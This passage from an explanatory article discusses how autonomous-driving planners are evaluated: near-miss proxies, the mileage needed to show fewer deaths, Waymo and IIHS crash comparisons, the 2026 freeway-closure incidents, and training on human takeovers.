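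A predicted collision is occasionally correct. When a driver is about to run a red light into crossing traffic, a predictor that assigns the crash some probability gives the planner a reason to keep clear. Training that pushes every colliding future to the bottom of the ranking could remove this warning, and the change would count as an improvement in the scene collision rate (SCR).

### Near misses as a substitute for crashes

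Traffic engineers had a similar problem long before self-driving cars. A junction may have only one or two injury crashes a year, so it takes many years to tell from crashes alone whether a new layout is safer. Engineers therefore also count near misses, using what they call surrogate safety measures.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | Time until two road users would collide if both kept their speed and direction | A car is 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second, which gives 4 seconds |
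| Post-encroachment time | Time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it | A car reaches a crossing 1.2 seconds after a cyclist has cleared it |
| Hard braking | Deceleration above a set limit | A car slows from 15 to 5 metres per second in two seconds, or 5 m/s² |

Time to collision depends on an assumption about how people will move. Post-encroachment time uses only observed movements, but it suits crossing paths better than one car following another. Hard braking is easy to record but ambiguous, because it may mean the driver just avoided a crash, and drivers who never notice a hazard don't brake at all.

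Researchers can validate a near-miss measure by counting near misses at many sites and checking whether the sites with more near misses also have more crashes in police records. They can also use extreme-value models to estimate how often near misses would become crashes, based on how quickly near misses become rarer as they get closer to a collision.

Suppose cameras record 100 encounters a year with a post-encroachment time below 1 second. Let x be the number of seconds by which an encounter falls short of that threshold, so a collision corresponds to x = 1. A common model for the tail gives the probability that a near miss reaches x as:

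P = (1 + ξx/σ)<sup>−1/ξ</sup>

Here σ is the scale of the shortfalls and ξ is the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e<sup>−x/σ</sup>. With σ = 0.2 seconds, three slightly different values of ξ give very different results.

| ξ | Probability that a near miss is a crash | Expected crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 1.7 |

A hundred near misses may not be enough to tell these shapes apart. Researchers therefore need to check how well the curve fits the near misses and compare the model's estimate with later crashes.

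Driving scores use similar measures, but their thresholds don't seem to come from crash records. The 1-metre and 1.5-metre collision tests described earlier are geometric choices. The weights may not reflect crash risk either. Failing the time-to-collision check takes 5/12, or 0.42, off a plan's PDMS, while a crash takes off at most 1. If only 0.7% of near misses became crashes, as in the middle row, the score would weight each near miss about 60 times too heavily as an estimate of crash risk. A heavy penalty may still be useful in training, since it gives the planner feedback before a crash occurs.

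Even a threshold that is well validated for human drivers might not carry over to a self-driving car. People have near misses because they are distracted or misjudge a gap. A car whose sensors miss an obstacle may drive into it without braking, and a near-miss count based on the same sensors would leave that obstacle out. Training the car to lower this count could make the problem worse, because it could reduce detected near misses without affecting crashes into obstacles the sensors miss.

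### How many miles it takes to show fewer deaths

Developers need proxies because deaths are very rare per mile. If deaths occur independently at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is e<sup>−λn</sup>. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers, a fleet must drive enough miles without a death that this probability is at most 5% when λ is the human rate. That takes at least −ln(0.05)/λ miles, or about 3/λ.

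The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which gives the often-quoted requirement of 275 million miles. The rate later rose and was about 1.2 in 2024, so the requirement is now closer to 250 million miles. The required distance increases quickly if anyone dies during those miles.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed at 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed at 1.2 per 100 million |
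|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 250 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 395 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 525 million |

A test fleet of 50 cars, each driving 60,000 miles a year, would need more than 90 years to cover 275 million miles. Strictly speaking, the count also starts again after any software change that could affect safety.

Showing a modest improvement takes far more driving. A fleet whose true death rate was 20% below 1.09 would need to drive about 5 billion miles for an even chance of passing the test.

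By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance needed, with zero deaths, to show an improvement on the older national death rate. But the national rate includes freeways and country roads, while the cars in Waymo's comparison drove on city streets. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to test for a difference in deaths. Instead, it offers useful evidence from another proxy, a simulation in which its software replaced drivers in reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who initiated them and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

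### Waymo's crash record

Injury crashes are common enough to compare between driverless cars and human drivers. Waymo compares the crashes its driverless cars had through June 2026 with the number expected if humans had driven the same distance on similar streets. It counts all crashes, regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
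| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

(The counts are calculated from the published differences and percentages, so they may be off by one or two.)

The injury figure for human drivers includes an adjustment for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the difference would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

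*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), also found a large difference between Waymo and human drivers in crashes from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal regulator, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They judged that 22% of the 736 incidents, which included other companies' cars, were or might be serious enough. By this standard, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers (1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive).

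The two comparisons give different results for individual cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the IIHS study found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco. Waymo's own figures for injury crashes are 71% fewer in Phoenix and 90% fewer in San Francisco. The comparisons cover different crash outcomes and years, but the choice of human drivers probably matters too. Waymo adjusts the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs. In Austin, the IIHS study found a slightly higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

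The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two further limits of the IIHS study, which also apply to Waymo's comparison. Both analyses leave out freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, and robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in its car, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%. Empty seats are therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference.

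In 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, one vehicle ran into the back of another. Most were probably other drivers hitting the Waymo car. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of rear-ending others was 91% lower than that of human drivers, while its rate of being rear-ended was only 40% lower. NAVSIM's collision check ignores some crashes in which the car is hit from behind, so a planner trained on it would learn little about the most common type of injury crash in Waymo's record.

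These results are strong evidence that the whole service crashes less than human drivers on the streets it uses. They can't show which training method helped, because Waymo pools the data from all its software releases and the result also depends on its sensors, maps, remote assistance and choice of where to operate. Waymo researchers helped develop two of the ranking methods described earlier, Tian and Goel's method and *VL-DPO*, but the crash data don't show whether the cars on the road use either.

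### A failure without a collision

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them.

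Waymo had already recalled its software after 13 construction-zone incidents in April and May, according to *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026). The regulator said the earlier fixes hadn't worked.

Waymo says that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and no car hit anything, so the drive would count as a success if judged only by collisions. It would also pass a road-edge check if the map didn't include the closure. The incident doesn't affect the 82% figure either, because that comparison covers only surface streets.

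Measuring distance from a recorded trajectory could reveal this failure. If the human driver in a log followed the diversion, a plan that went straight would end up far from the recorded path. This is an advantage of keeping the recorded future in a ranking, but it helps only if the training logs contain enough closures. A separate rule for closures would also work if the program had a label showing where each one began.

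### Learning from human takeovers

Drivers who supervise an automated car take over when they don't like what it is doing, sometimes long before a collision. Takeovers are closer to real outcomes than a score computed from a log, because they happen on the road, in situations the model's own driving led to.

Driver takeovers are still imperfect labels. A driver may take over too late, in which case a car trained to copy the recording also learns to react late. Drivers may also interrupt a plan that was fine. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for both problems in *Improving While Deployed*, using 11,162 takeovers from cars in three Chinese cities.

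For each moment before a takeover, their program creates versions of the driver's correction that start 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. In one scene, the driver swerved late to avoid a street cleaner, and the shifted versions swerve sooner. But on a sharply curved ramp, some shifted versions leave the road. The program therefore adds the model's own 32 plans and three random variations of each.

A separate network learns to score these candidates. In normal driving, it learns to give the highest score to the one closest to the recorded path. In the six seconds before a takeover, it also learns to score the recorded path lower relative to the alternatives, with no label saying which alternative is right. This avoids the assumption behind preference pairs that one particular path should rank higher.

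The best-scoring candidate then replaces the recorded path as a training target, but only in those six seconds and only if it scores clearly higher. This replaced about a third of the targets. Finally, the driving model learns to imitate the revised set.

Ren and colleagues tested the results in 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from other takeovers.

| Training | Scenes passed |
|---|---|
| Before further training | 70.9% |
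| Imitating the recorded takeovers | 75.3% |
| Targets chosen by hand-written rules | 75.1% |
| Training directly against the learned scorer | 77.3% |
| Targets chosen by the learned scorer | 81.6% |

Choosing targets with hand-written rules (the paper cites NAVSIM for these) worked no better than copying the drivers. Training the model directly to score well also did worse than using the scorer to choose targets. The researchers suggest that the model moved towards paths the scorer hadn't been trained to judge, which would be another case of extremal Goodhart.

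But the test again relies on a proxy. The other traffic repeats its recorded movements, and a scene counts as passed mainly if the car doesn't hit a vehicle, an obstacle or a kerb. Navigation problems caused 35.8% of the original takeovers, more than any other category, and a collision check is weak evidence that the car now takes the correct turn. Ren and colleagues don't report whether drivers took over less often after the update, which would have been a more direct test.

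### A test of the whole chain

A developer with a large fleet could test every step at once by training two versions of a planner that differ only in the preference stage. A third version, trained on randomly shuffled rankings, would be the control. The developer could score all three in open and closed loop, put them through its normal safety checks, then assign them to cars at random and compare what happens on the road.

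The main obstacle is the number of miles needed. The table shows roughly how far each version would have to drive for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction at the 5% significance level. The near-miss rate is made up, and the other rates come from the Waymo and IIHS figures.

| Event | Rate per million miles | Miles per version |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 1,000 | 350,000 |
| Crash serious enough to report to the police | 1.28 | 280 million |
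| Injury crash | 0.67 | 530 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | More than 30 billion |

Comparing injury crashes between just two versions would take almost four times the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026. A much smaller company could compare near misses, but the results would be evidence about crashes only if the near-miss measure had been validated for automated cars.

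Past software releases could provide that validation without a new experiment. For each release, a developer already has offline scores, simulation results, records of takeovers or near misses, and eventually crash records. Comparing these across many releases would show which early measures predicted the later ones, although other things change between releases too. Outsiders can't currently make this comparison. Teoh and colleagues note that US companies don't have to report how far their automated cars drive, and Waymo's published totals combine all its releases.
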